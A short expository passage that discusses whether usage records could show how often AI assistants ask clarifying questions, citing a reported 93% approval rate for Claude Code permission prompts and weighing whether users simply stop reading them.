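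Records of everyday use could fill some of this gap if they showed how often an assistant asked a clarifying question and what the user did next. Ji and colleagues cite a related figure from Anthropic, which reports that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. These prompts ask whether the agent may take a particular step, so they aren't quite clarifying questions. The high approval rate may mean that the agent usually proposes what its user wants. It may also mean that people have stopped reading the prompts, and Anthropic did introduce a more automatic mode partly because users were tired of approving them.
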